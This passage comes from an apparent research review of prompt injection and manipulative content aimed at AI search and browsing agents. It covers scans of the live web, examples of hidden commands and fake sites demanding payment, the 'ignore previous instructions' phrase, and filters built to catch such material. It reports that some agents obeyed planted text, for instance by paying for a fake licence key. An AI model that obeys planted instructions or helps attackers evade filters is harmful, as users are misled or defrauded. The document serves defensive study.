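| GPT-2 perplexity | 3.51 | 3.29 | 0.675 |
| Log-rank | 1.88 | 1.78 | 0.615 |
| Binoculars | 1.17 | 1.14 | 0.650 |

All three detectors did only slightly better than guessing, which would give an AUROC of 0.5. Planted text had lower scores than real posts, presumably because a language model had written it in smooth, complete sentences, while people on Reddit use slang and make typing errors. These AUROCs are for flagging low scores, but a standard perplexity filter flags high ones. It would therefore tend to remove real posts and keep the advertising, and its AUROC with GPT-2 perplexity would be 1 − 0.675, or 0.325.

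Reversing the filter doesn't solve the problem. Removing every snippet with a GPT-2 score below 3.29, the average for planted text, would catch about half of the planted snippets. If scores roughly follow a normal distribution with the spread reported in the paper, it would also remove about 31% of the genuine ones. An attacker could then avoid the filter by writing less smoothly.

### Asking a model to check each result

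A language model could instead read every search result and judge whether someone was trying to manipulate the agent. Zhang and colleagues calculated that this would increase the number of model calls by 33% to 61%. Checking only user-generated content would increase it by 7% to 11%. These percentages probably overstate the extra computation, because judging a 25-word snippet takes far less than writing a section of a report.

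The objection to this method is its cost, since the paper gives no detection rate for it. The model that Dong and colleagues used as a filter missed more than half of their planted pages. The sentence about Sol Azteca would be harder to catch, because nothing in it shows whether the restaurant exists.

A small, specialised detector would need less compute for each check. But Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody has a suitable collection of planted and honest posts to train it on, and that attackers would keep changing their methods. The detector could also discard honest posts just because they name a product.

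### Checking the finished report

A developer could also leave the search results alone and look for signs of manipulation in the answer. Zhang and colleagues used two automatic measures of similarity in meaning to compare each report that named an invented product with the clean report on the same question. As a baseline, they compared clean reports on different questions within the same topic.

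The attacked reports were more similar to their clean versions than the clean reports were to one another. On one measure, average similarity was 0.857 to 0.889 for the attacked reports and 0.723 to 0.796 among the clean ones. WARP adds a sentence or two and leaves most of the report unchanged, so a check for large changes won't detect it.

The baseline makes this test less informative, because two reports on differently worded questions would probably differ more than two reports on the same question. Comparing two clean runs of the same question would have shown whether the attack changed a report more than chance does. A developer wouldn't have a clean version for comparison, though. The result rules out simple checks of overall similarity or style, but not a check that looks for evidence that each recommended business exists.

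### Blocking user-generated content

Blocking the sites where the attacker could post was the only defence that stopped the attack. Zhang and colleagues gave Co-Storm a block-list of eight platforms: Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora. They then reran all 176 questions, without planted text, to see what the reports would lose without those sites.

| Average per question | No blocking | Platforms blocked |
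|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Length in words | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources | 0.604 | 0.585 |

Co-Storm didn't run more searches to replace the missing pages, so its reports used fewer sources and were slightly shorter. A language model trained to grade text scored the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and their average score fell by only 0.04 points.

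Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that blocking makes the reports worse, and they argue that their measures miss much of the damage. The quality score mostly reflects how well the model writes, and GPT-4o-mini can write a fluent report from almost any sources. The diversity score compares the sources' meaning but doesn't fully capture the difference between a company's help page and a customer's story of trying to cancel. The argument is reasonable, particularly for restaurants or customer service, where first-hand experience may be what the user wants, but it concerns damage the test didn't measure. Asking people with these questions which report helped them more would be a better test.

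Blocking user-generated pages could also harm other agents more. OmniThink retrieves only about six pages per question, and nearly a quarter of them are user-generated, so blocking would leave it with four or five on average.

The list of eight platforms also has gaps. In the paper's examples about Xfinity, the agents repeatedly cite the company's customer forum, and another example uses customer reviews on Drugs.com. Neither site is on the list. A longer block-list would cover these two sites but miss other forums. An allow-list, which names the only sites an agent may read, would have to exclude all such sites to give the same protection.

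## What scans of the live web have found

In most experiments so far, researchers wrote the hostile text themselves. Several security teams have instead searched the public web for text that other people aimed at AI systems. Nearly all of what they found was hidden from human visitors, and much of it looks more like protest or a joke than fraud.

### A search through 1.2 billion web addresses

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed published count. The researchers processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive that saves copies of billions of web pages each month. This gave them 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

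Running a detection model on every page would have cost too much, so the researchers searched for phrases. They collected typical injection wording, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, from research papers, industry reports and blogs, then swapped in synonyms until they had 3,963 phrases. They used the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which looks for all the phrases in one pass through a page, so a longer list barely slows the search.

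The search produced 27,860 matches in Common Crawl. Some came from articles and tutorials about prompt injection, so the researchers examined the text around each match, grouped matches with the same wording and position, and judged whether the phrase was an instruction to a machine or a quotation. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000.

The paper's headline total is higher, at 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. The other 3,312 came from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. The researchers searched these services only for matching pages, so the additions show more kinds of injection but can't be used to estimate how common injections are.

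The review was also less strict for HTTP headers, which a server sends ahead of a page and browsers don't display. Khodayari and colleagues counted every match in a header as an injection, since such phrases have no normal use there. That is reasonable, but just over half of the injections (7,887 of 15,387) were in headers. Of the 23,319 matches found elsewhere, they counted only 7,500 (32%) as injections after review.

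A few people or programs may be responsible for much of the total, since 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. About half of the hosts used the same header field, X-LLM, and almost exactly the same number carried one template, an order to return a fixed piece of text forever. This match suggests that a single product or operator put the template on all of those hosts.

Some injections had more than one purpose. Over half (8,894) were meant to disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce junk such as random numbers. The aim of 4,093 was to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, and 3,096 tested whether a visitor was an AI. Only 1,521, about 10%, were meant to promote a product, source or person, and 541 of those came from a single website. Its pages told models to treat the site as the authoritative source on its subject and to trust no other.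 Thirteen injections were meant to steal data.

### How many were visible

In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues opened the pages with an injection in their ordinary elements and checked whether a visitor could see it.

| Where the injection was | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In headers, comments or other data that browsers never display | 10,779 | 70.1% |
| In page elements, but hidden by styling | 2,703 | 17.6% |
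| In page elements and visible | 236 | 1.5% |
| Gone, or on a page that wouldn't load | 1,669 | 10.8% |

The true number of visible injections is probably somewhat higher than 236. If the injections the researchers couldn't check were visible as often as those they could, there would be about 130 more.

The tests for visibility were also strict. Text was most often counted as hidden because its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1. Accessibility guidelines recommend that minimum for ordinary text, but most people can read mid-grey lettering just below it. Another 1,802 injections were counted as hidden because they were outside the visible part of the browser window. If these include text that visitors could scroll to, some of the "hidden" injections were visible in the usual sense. That would also explain why 69% of the 236 visible injections were at the top left of the page and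 almost none were in footers.

Even after generous corrections, most of the injections in this collection were hidden. In principle, a developer could remove nearly all of them by giving the model only what a person would see.

However, many tools don't do this. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) describes a small test on a fake council page about bin collections. He put six instructions on the page, five hidden and one visible, including one to tell the user that a £52 service was free. His text extractor dropped two of the hidden instructions, which were in a code comment and an image description. It kept the other three because it read the page's text without applying the styling that made them invisible, so the model received them in the same form as the collection days.

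### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different injections from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four forms: plain text, the page's HTML code, the server's full response, and a snapshot of the page as a browser laid it out. A person read every answer from the 5,200 trials.

The models followed the injected instructions in 81 trials, or 1.6%. The paper's headline figure of 8% is for small models reading plain text. Across all 13 models, the rate was 3.9% for plain text, 1.1% for both HTML and snapshots, and 0.2% for full responses. The researchers attribute the difference to clues in HTML that a piece of text is hidden, which are lost in plain text. Some of the difference also arose because HTML and full responses were often too long for the models, which failed to produce a usable summary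 in 20.3% and 25.8% of trials, respectively.

The plain-text rate may also be too low. Converting a page to text normally discards headers and comments, so if the sample included injections in either, some plain-text trials contained no injection.

These trials can't show whether a model would treat a false claim as true. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model followed the injected instruction instead of summarising the page. If they had included the CedarPass article, with its invented security audit, a summary that repeated the audit claim would not have counted as a successful attack.

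### Google's scans and the harmless matches

Google also searched Common Crawl, whose monthly editions contain two to three billion pages, but relied more on a language model. It first searched for common injection phrases. Its Gemini model then classified each suspicious passage by its intent and by whether it fit the rest of the document, and people checked the results.

The first step alone was nearly useless as a detector because most of the matches were harmless. Many were in research papers, educational posts and security articles about prompt injection. Google gives no false positive rate, but Khodayari and colleagues rejected 68% of their matches outside headers, which suggests the scale of the problem. These shares of matches don't show what proportion of all honest pages a phrase filter would block. That proportion would be tiny, because few pages mention prompt injection.

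Some legitimate pages contain real instructions to AI systems. *Fooling AI Agents*, a report by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens with a visible instruction telling AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them. Google found website owners who used injections to add helpful context to AI summaries. It considers these injections benign, but notes that the same method could add misinformation.

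Google also found pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, and companies promoting themselves. One promotional text seemed to come from an automated search optimisation product. The few attempts at theft or destruction were crude, and Google thought most came from individual website owners running experiments or playing pranks.

Google repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It didn't publish the number of cases, so this could be a rise from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. It also didn't say whether it adjusted for the size of each edition, and a larger edition could produce the same rise even if malicious injections had become no more common. One large website could also shift the total, given how concentrated the injections were in Khodayari and colleagues' data.

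It also isn't clear what Google counts as malicious. Its headings apply the word only to data theft and destruction, but Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) includes search manipulation in its summary of the malicious findings. If Google means only data theft and destruction, the 32% figure doesn't measure whether more companies are trying to influence recommendations.

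### Ten examples from Forcepoint

In the same week of April 2026, the security company Forcepoint published ten examples from live websites. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani, reports that Forcepoint's monitoring flagged pages containing any of four phrases. Two were versions of "ignore previous instructions", and two began with "if you are" and referred to a language model.

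Nine of the ten injections were hidden. One of those was a request for a $5,000 PayPal payment, and another was an instruction for the AI to offer a poem about corn instead of answering questions about the page. The visible one was a command to delete files, printed in an ordinary section of a page. Sewani suggests that its author either didn't care whether people saw it or expected nobody to read that part.

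Sewani thinks similar text on several sites points to organised tools. According to Help Net Security, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Both could be right, since people can copy the same text from a public example without working together. Ten selected cases can't settle this or show how common such pages are.

Sewani also describes the problem Google had with harmless matches. Security writers quote attacks to explain them, so a phrase search finds their articles as well as real attacks. He recommends checking whether the text is hidden and whether it addresses an AI directly. Those checks would help with the nine hidden examples, but text in plain view passes the first check and an ordinary false claim passes both.

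### A fake software library and a fake DeBank

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in mid-2026, examines individual sites in more detail. It describes two operations that used search optimisation to attract AI agents. In this respect, they resemble the attacks researchers have tested in laboratories more closely than most of the scanned pages do.

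The first was a website with documentation for requests-secure-v2, a supposed Python library. The site's code was full of keywords that a developer, or an agent helping one, might search for when an installation failed. Text positioned off the screen said that the agent had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. The same demand appeared in the page's structured data, which site owners include to help search engines interpret a page. Anyone who paid received a fake key.

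Some of the fraud was also visible, so removing the hidden text would still have left a page selling a worthless key. A person who opened the site saw technical documentation and the same options to pay by card or cryptocurrency. The site resembles the hypothetical BirchPass page, where a requirement that serves the seller looks like a normal technical step.

Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, gave it no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models. No real money was at risk. Four models paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler didn't report testing the page without its hidden text, so the result can't show how much of the effect came from the hidden demand rather than the visible one.

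Ten code repositories from the same operator linked to similar websites. According to SC Media, the operator used these sites to ask agents for small payments for purposes such as settling copyright disputes or downloading market analyses. The operator's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the fake library charged, so Zscaler suspects the money came from earlier schemes. The wallet's receipts are therefore not evidence that this site fooled any agent outside the test.

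The second operation imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Visitors saw a copy of a finance website, while a hidden passage contained instructions for models to rank the site first for DeBank searches and not to mention "auction", a word in its address that might have revealed the imitation. The site's structured data falsely named the real DeBank site as the publisher.

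Zscaler asked the 26 models which addresses were trustworthy. None accepted the fake DeBank site when they were also given the real one. Only GPT-5.4 accepted it when the other sources didn't include the real site, and only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when the fake page was the sole source. Access to the real site may well have helped, but chance could explain differences this small.

### The visible part of a page with hidden commands

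Unit 42 reported more sites of this kind in March 2026. One sold running shoes, and another pretended to be the official site of a betting company. A third advertised "military glasses" and contained 24 hidden injections meant to get the advert past an AI reviewer, though Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a real review system.

| Site | Hidden from visitors | Visible to visitors |
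|---|---|---|
| Fake Python library | Demand to buy a $3 licence key | Documentation and the same payment options |
| Fake DeBank | Command to rank the site first | Imitation of a finance website |
| Military glasses | 24 injections aimed at an AI reviewer | False discount and fake comments |
| Running shoes | Command to buy the shoes | Offer of a "limited" model at half price |
| Fake betting site | None reported | Footer text calling it the official and only trusted site |

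A filter that removed everything in the middle column would still leave the deception in the right-hand column for the first four sites. The betting site had no reported hidden text for a filter to remove. Of the examples in these reports, its footer is the closest to a plain false claim like the one about CedarPass's audit.

The reports also overlap. The running-shoe site is on both Zscaler's and Unit 42's lists, and Unit 42 and Forcepoint both describe the page with the request for $5,000. The companies may therefore have found some of the same attackers.

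### Why the scans and the experiments seem to disagree

The scans mostly found hidden commands, which models rarely obeyed. In experiments such as SearchGEO, visible false claims succeeded far more often than hidden commands. These experiments suggest that removing hidden text would leave the most effective attacks untouched, although someone who knew only the scans might expect it to solve most of the problem.

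Both sets of results can be right, because the scans could only find what they searched for. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of their injections try to replace the model's task. But most of their search phrases were typical of that kind of command, so a high figure was almost certain. The figure applies only to the pages that matched, not to all pages written to influence AI systems.

Of the four password-manager pages in the studio's search, only AlderPass's might have matched, and only if its command to AI assistants used a familiar phrase. Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking and the sentence about Sol Azteca contained no commands. The fake reviews of the Apollo-9 fitness tracker would probably have gone undetected too. Google's second step wouldn't have helped with pages like these, because a false recommendation in a product review fits the rest of the document.

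Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or forbid automated copying, so it lacks most social media, which Google has left for a separate study. It probably also has few recent Reddit threads, because Reddit restricts search engines. Khodayari and colleagues traced only 1.8% of the injections they found in Common Crawl to comments and other user posts, but the archive lacks many of the sites where people post. They also note that a site can show an injection only to AI agents and send Common Crawl a clean page.

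The researchers describe their total as a lower bound for explicit text injections and say the number of unseen cases is unknown. The scans therefore can't show how common visible false claims are relative to hidden commands.

### What it would take to count false claims

A scan for false claims would have to start from users' questions instead of suspicious phrases. Researchers could collect a broad sample of questions, put them to several search agents, and save every page and snippet the agents received. These records would also show how often each page reached an agent, which researchers can't learn by counting pages in an archive. Chen, Hong and colleagues saved Google results in a similar way to study old-fashioned search spam.

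Reviewers would then pick out the claims that could change an answer and check them against evidence from outside the page. For CedarPass, they could ask the auditor. For Sol Azteca, they could look for a business licence or call nearby restaurants. They could not confirm or disprove some claims, such as a customer's account of a supplement, so the count would need a separate category for them.

A false claim can also be an honest mistake or an outdated price. To count deliberate manipulation, the researchers would need evidence about the publisher, such as common ownership of several sites, identical passages, or accounts that always recommend the same company. Some of this evidence is public, but only the platforms can see much of the rest. A single false page from an unknown author might leave no such evidence.

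The work would be slow even with good records. If one retrieved page in 1,000 contained a planted false claim, reviewers would need to check about 25,000 pages to find roughly 25 such claims, enough to estimate the rate with a standard error of about 20% of its value. At ten minutes a page, that would take about 4,200 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. If the rate were one in 100, they could get the same precision from 2,500 pages.

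A language model could do the first round of checking, but the researchers would have to measure how much it missed. They could add known false pages to the saved results, without publishing them, and see how many the model and the reviewers caught. The researchers could also check a random sample of the pages the model passed.

Even a complete count of false claims would leave out DogwoodPass's page, which is optimised for AI systems but true.

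## True pages rewritten so that AI systems cite them

DogwoodPass did pass its security audit, and its owner rewrote the page to suit AI systems without adding anything false. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) sets strict rules for a faithful rewrite. The writer may not add, remove or change any fact, name, date, number or quotation, but may reorganise the page, rephrase its sentences and give more prominence to statistics and references it already contains. DogwoodPass's owner went slightly beyond these rules by adding true details from elsewhere, but a filter would have the same difficulty with either kind of page.

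### What the usual checks find

A fact-checker would compare the page's claims with outside evidence and find them correct, and a command detector would find no commands. A perplexity filter would also have trouble flagging the page, as it did with the text planted in user-written pages, because a language model's rewrite is usually fluent.

*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* tested a perplexity filter on 616 lists of search results, each containing one rewritten page and nine honest ones. The researchers set the threshold so that 99% of a separate sample of 120 honest pages would pass. The filter flagged 15 of the 616 rewritten pages (2.4%) and 4.5% of the honest ones, so it was almost twice as likely to flag an honest page as a rewritten one.

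The same paper presents GEO Defender, a defence that learns from examples what optimised pages look like, rather than looking for false claims, commands or odd text. It then makes the answering model less likely to see or cite those pages. Its results are the strongest evidence so far that filtering can work on this kind of page.

### Training a reranker on pairs of pages

A reranker is a model that reorders search results before they reach the answering model. In these tests, it scored ten pages for relevance and passed along the top five. The researchers left a small existing reranker, Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, unchanged and trained an add-on that adjusts its scores.

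The training data came from 12 questions. For each question, the researchers collected ten web pages and had three automated GEO methods rewrite one of them, which gave 36 cases. Each case produced two pairs, one that trained the add-on to favour the original page over its rewritten version and one that trained it to favour a different honest page over the rewrite. The second pair was meant to keep the add-on from just learning the quirks of particular before-and-after pairs.

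To measure what the add-on changes, the researchers convert the ten scores into probabilities that total 1, with and without the add-on. For a page d, the change is

r(d) = log [p_new(d) / p_old(d)]

A positive r means that the add-on has moved the page up, and a negative r means that it has moved it down. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log σ(β × [r(honest page) − r(rewritten page)])

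Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is set to 0.1. Suppose the add-on raises the original page's score by 0.5 and lowers the rewritten page's by 2. The difference is 2.5, and the loss falls from 0.693, its value before training, to about 0.576. (The total used to convert scores into probabilities is the same for both pages, so it cancels out.)

The full loss sums the terms for both kinds of pair, weighted 1.10 for the original page and 0.90 for the other honest page. A third term, weighted 0.15, is the squared difference between r for the two honest pages. It makes the add-on less likely to reduce the other terms by promoting one honest page and neglecting the other.

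This loss keeps falling as the gap widens, even after the rewritten page is back where its original would have been, so training can push the page well below that point.

### Written guidance for the answering model

Some rewritten pages will still reach the top five, so GEO Defender also gives the answering model a list of rules. To build the list, the researchers had the model answer the training questions. Another model compared the runs that avoided the rewritten page with those that cited it or rejected honest pages. It then proposed changes to the rules, and a simple program checked their format. The first draft came from six of the 36 cases, and three batches of ten were used to refine it.

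Each rule describes signs of manipulation, signs that a page is honest, and cases where the rule doesn't apply. The answering model can use a page normally, keep it as a fallback or ignore it. The method doesn't require retraining that model, so a search company could use it with a commercial model it can't modify.

### The results

The researchers tested GEO Defender on 88 new questions. Seven GEO methods each rewrote one page per question, giving the 616 cases. An attack succeeded if the answer cited the rewritten page. The fixed warning in the table was an instruction to the model to prefer claims that other results supported and not to cite a page just because it was polished.

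| Answering model | No defence | Fixed warning | GEO Defender | Honest pages cited with GEO Defender, relative to a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.45% | 36.36% | 5.03% | 86.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.92% | 48.38% | 5.52% | 105.25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49.35% | 49.03% | 5.19% | 87.19% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 52.76% | 50.32% | 7.47% | 87.64% |
| GLM-5.2 | 51.14% | 50.81% | 7.79% | 103.84% |
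| Average | 50.32% | 46.98% | 6.20% | 94.12% |

The last column compares the number of honest pages cited with the number cited when none of the ten had been rewritten. The 94.12% doesn't mean that the model cited 94.12% of the same pages, because the figure would stay the same if the model dropped one honest page and cited another. Without a defence, the average was 87.80%, partly because the rewritten page had replaced one of the honest ones.

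The researchers also tested each part separately on GPT-5.5. The reranker alone reduced the success rate to 10.06% and kept honest citations at 98.79%. The written rules alone reduced the success rate to 10.39%, but honest citations fell to 77.99%. The reranker, a small model that read only the question and the pages, was therefore enough to get most of the benefit with little loss of honest evidence.

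The rules also worked when the researchers built them with one answering model and used them with another. With the same reranker in place, every combination had a success rate between 4.06% and 9.09%.

A reranker trained on 36 cases detected a signal in rewritten pages, which rules out the simplest argument against filtering, that there is no signal to detect.

### How far below the original page

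The 50.32% success rate may not be entirely due to rewriting, because an ordinary page also has a chance of being cited. Before any defence was applied, the reranker put the rewritten page in its top five in 345 of the 616 cases, or 56%. The answering models then cited about 90% of those pages on average.

*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* doesn't report how often the models cited the original pages, or how the researchers chose which page to rewrite. If they chose at random, the original would have reached the top five half the time. If the models cited it at the same 90% rate when it did, they would have cited it in about 45% of all cases. Rewriting would then have raised the page's citation rate by about 5 percentage points, and GEO Defender would have lowered it by 44.

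On these assumptions, the defence makes a true page much less likely to be cited than if its owner had left it alone, so it does far more than cancel an unfair advantage. The researchers could easily measure the missing baseline, since they already had answers based on the original pages.

The defended answers seem to be about as good as answers based on the original ten pages. GPT-5.5 compared each pair and found an average difference of −0.01 on a scale from −2 to 2, rating about a quarter of the defended answers worse and a quarter better. The researchers didn't make this comparison for undefended answers, so it isn't clear whether the rewritten pages had made those answers worse.

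### What the reranker may have recognised

Four of the seven GEO methods were absent from GEO Defender's training data, including the original techniques of Aggarwal and colleagues. GEO Defender handled those techniques and one other unseen method about as well as the methods in its training data. Its protection against the remaining two unseen methods varied more between answering models but was still substantial.

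This is good evidence that the reranker learned more than the patterns of three rewriting programs. But all seven methods are automated and have the same aim, while the honest pages came straight from a web search, so the reranker may partly have learned to recognise pages that a language model had recently edited. The researchers could test this by having a model proofread honest pages without trying to make them more visible, then checking whether the reranker demoted them too.

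They also didn't test pages that honest publishers had optimised, but the attack pages in effect provide that test. If DogwoodPass's owner used one of the seven methods without changing the facts, the result would be just like an attack page. The reranker has no information about the owner's motives, so it would treat both alike. The 6.20% is therefore also the best available estimate of how often GEO Defender would let an honest optimised page be cited.

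The researchers describe the rewritten pages as factually consistent with their originals but do not report checking this. According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, the original GEO techniques did not strongly require added statistics or references to be true. Some of the 616 pages may therefore contain invented figures, and demoting those pages would be easier to justify.

Zheng and colleagues gave faithful rewrites the opposite label, training their filter, C-GEO Guard, to classify them as honest. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each page in two ways, one that kept the facts and one that added a false claim with fake support. The filter flagged 2.30% of text passages from untouched search results and 2.16% when one page had been faithfully rewritten, so honest optimisation brought no extra penalty. It flagged 10.27% when the rewrite contained the false claim.

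C-GEO Guard also reduced the average success rate of the false claims from 55.7% to 29.2% across three answering models. But its effectiveness seems to depend partly on how the attacks were written. The original instructions required each false claim to appear in at least three places. When the researchers used independently written instructions without that requirement, the filter's relative reduction in the success rate on one answering model fell from 47.4% to 32.0%. A false claim that a seller stated only once, in a plain sentence, might be even harder to catch.

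Both filters were trained on rewritten pages, but their developers chose different kinds of rewrites to penalise. As a result, one filter would demote DogwoodPass's page and the other would probably leave it alone.

### Looking for persuasion

Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, had taken another approach in May 2026. Their system looks for text that tries to persuade a model, and they designed it for the attacks on Amazon listings that Jin and colleagues had developed. It combines three signals:

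- perplexity, to catch the strange character strings;
- a score from GPT-4o for appeals to authority, steering towards a conclusion, claims of superiority over competitors, and urgency or novelty;
- similarity to the competing listings, because attackers often borrow their vocabulary.

SCI-Defense moves a listing to last place if its perplexity or combined score is too high. On 600 Amazon listings, it caught all the character strings, 95.2% of the reasoned comparisons and 83.0% of the fake reviews, with no reported false positives. On 600 ordinary web passages, it caught only 0.8% of the fake reviews.

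The system's first threshold flagged about 85% of honest listings for car parts, because real sellers also write phrases such as "superior corrosion resistance". The researchers fixed this for the listings they tested by raising the threshold and changing how much individual signals counted, but a different market might need different settings.

A revised version of the paper scores five persuasive techniques, including appeals to popularity. It reports that SCI-Defense caught 89.6% of the comparisons and 96.2% of the reviews on Amazon listings, with a false positive rate of 1.2%. On web pages, SCI-Defense caught 50% of the comparisons and 77% of the reviews.

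The revision also found that text length explained much of this success. The attacks had added so much text that a detector measuring only length did equally well, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers shortened the attacks so that the listings had a normal length, they worked less often, but 172 of the 197 successful attacks escaped SCI-Defense.

Most pages like DogwoodPass's would also get through. The revised system caught 70% of rewrites with invented quotations, but only 2.7% of those with added statistics and 2.1% of those rewritten in a more authoritative tone. Yu and colleagues treat style changes as legitimate, so they would count some of these misses as correct decisions. An added statistic is harder to judge because it could be true or invented.

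### Attackers who know the defence

Yu and colleagues also designed six new attacks to see what their May system would miss. It caught 83.3% of the attacks that used fake customer statistics but no more than 6.7% of any other kind. One of the most successful attacks replaced vague descriptions with exact measurements, such as an aluminium alloy's grade and thickness. The May system caught none of these, and the revised version caught 31%. If the measurements are real, they help the buyer, and a stricter filter would penalise sellers for giving precise details.

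Nobody has reported a comparable test of GEO Defender. The four unfamiliar GEO methods it was tested on were designed to increase visibility, not to get past its reranker. Its code is public, so an attacker could study the defence and adjust a page until the reranker stopped demoting it. The program that Jin and colleagues used on Amazon listings already worked in a similar way, revising its text after each ranking.

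A search company could keep its own version of the defence secret and retrain it as attacks changed. Adapting would then take attackers more time and money, which may discourage a small seller. But the 6.20% comes from attackers who did not try to avoid the defence, and the figure would probably be higher for attackers who did.

### Whether faithful rewriting is an attack

According to *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, optimisation and manipulation use the same mechanism but differ in intent. On this view, two people could publish the same words and only one would be attacking the search engine. Nestaas and colleagues had also found no clear line between optimisation and manipulation.

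The paper cites *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* for the point about intent, but that survey takes a different position. Its tests cover what a rewrite does and what its author discloses, and it says that reorganising paragraphs or adding a verified primary source will generally pass. If GEO Defender's attack pages do keep their facts, most would probably count as fair optimisation under these tests. Zheng and colleagues also class such pages as legitimate.

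The best argument for calling these rewrites attacks is that citations are limited, so a publisher that gains them takes them from others. In Aggarwal and colleagues' experiments, which the survey cites, adding references to a page increased the visibility of the fifth-ranked source by 115.1%, while the top source lost 30.3%. If the top source was the better page, readers now see less of it. But the same change could help a small company whose good page had been overlooked.

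Rewriting true pages seems to have little effect on the accuracy of AI answers. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, answers averaged 86.0% accuracy with untouched pages and 86.3% with a faithful rewrite, across three models. This is reassuring for factual questions but is weaker evidence about recommendations, such as the studio's choice of password manager.

Rewriting may not work very often. The survey describes a set of tests called C-SEO Bench, in which only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a significant improvement, none of them in question answering. In another test, SAGEO Arena, rewriting the body of a page reduced its final citation rate by about 6%, because the new version did worse in the earlier search stages. When rewriting raises citations this little, or lowers them, a search company has little reason to risk demoting honest pages to stop it.

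That risk is greatest for small publishers. According to the survey, a strict filter against promotional text could penalise small firms for describing their own products, while a loose one would favour companies that can publish many pages. A well-known password manager might keep its customers if AI systems stopped citing it, but DogwoodPass might depend on being cited.

A fairer reranker would try to put a rewritten page where its original would have ranked. The researchers could train one on the pairs of pages they already have, using a loss that is lowest when both versions get the same score. Owners would then neither gain nor lose from changes of style. The reranker would still have to distinguish these from real improvements, such as DogwoodPass's link to its audit report, which lets the studio's manager check the claim.

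## Why a filter that reads only the page cannot decide

A person can follow DogwoodPass's link to its audit report, but a typical input filter reads only the retrieved page.

### Four pages through a sanitiser

The simplest input filter is a rule-based sanitiser, which applies fixed patterns in a fixed order. A basic one might have four steps:

1. Delete hidden text, both in the page's code and on the page itself.
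2. Normalise characters, by replacing look-alike letters from other alphabets and removing invisible characters that break up a word.
3. Search for known attack phrases and delete the sentences that contain them.
4. Escape markup, by rewriting characters such as angle brackets so that they lose any special meaning. Otherwise a page could include a fake closing tag and make the rest of its text look like the developer's.

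The first step deals with a real problem. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a demonstration in which the security team at Brave, a browser company, hid commands for Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, in white text and code comments. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, it went to the user's email and fetched one-time passwords.

The studio's four pages have all their relevant text in plain view, so the same sanitiser does much less to them.

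| Step | AlderPass (command to AI assistants) | BirchPass (registration requirement) | CedarPass (false audit claim) | DogwoodPass (true audit claim) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete undisplayed text | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Normalise characters | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Match known phrases | Deletes the command if its wording is on the list | No match | No match | No match |
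| Escape markup | Words unchanged | Words unchanged | Words unchanged | Words unchanged |
| What the model receives | Sales copy, possibly with the command | The requirement | The false claim | The true claim |

AlderPass's owner can avoid the phrase list by rewording one line. The developer can then add more phrases, but a longer list also flags more honest text. Yu and colleagues tested two phrase lists on attacks against product rankings. Their own list caught 79% of the attacks written as reasoned comparisons and 71% of those written as fake reviews, but it also flagged 14.2% of honest texts. A published list caught 89% of the comparisons and 34% of the reviews, and flagged 19.6% of honest texts. The lists included words such as "first", "then", "best" and "unlike", which honest sellers often use.

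Deleting undisplayed text can also remove useful information. If DogwoodPass kept the reference to its audit report in a panel that opens when clicked, a strict sanitiser would remove the best evidence on the page.

### Quoted commands

A filter that looks for the phrase in AlderPass's command would match a security article quoting the command as well as the sales page. Scans of the live web matched many harmless pages in this way.

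A more flexible filter could allow commands that show signs of quotation, such as an introduction that calls the sentence an example. But AlderPass's owner could add those signs too, and a model might still act on the command. Blocking quoted commands would remove articles that warn people about the attack.

Developers can also train an injection classifier, a model that learns from labelled attacks and harmless text. Classifiers don't need to match an exact phrase, but they can rely too much on individual words. To measure this, *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced a test set called NotInject. Language models wrote its 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three words that are much more common in attacks than in ordinary requests.

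*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) used these sentences to test several safety classifiers. Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Two others, LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma, flagged none. A classifier can therefore avoid depending on trigger words, although one that flagged nothing would also score perfectly on this test.

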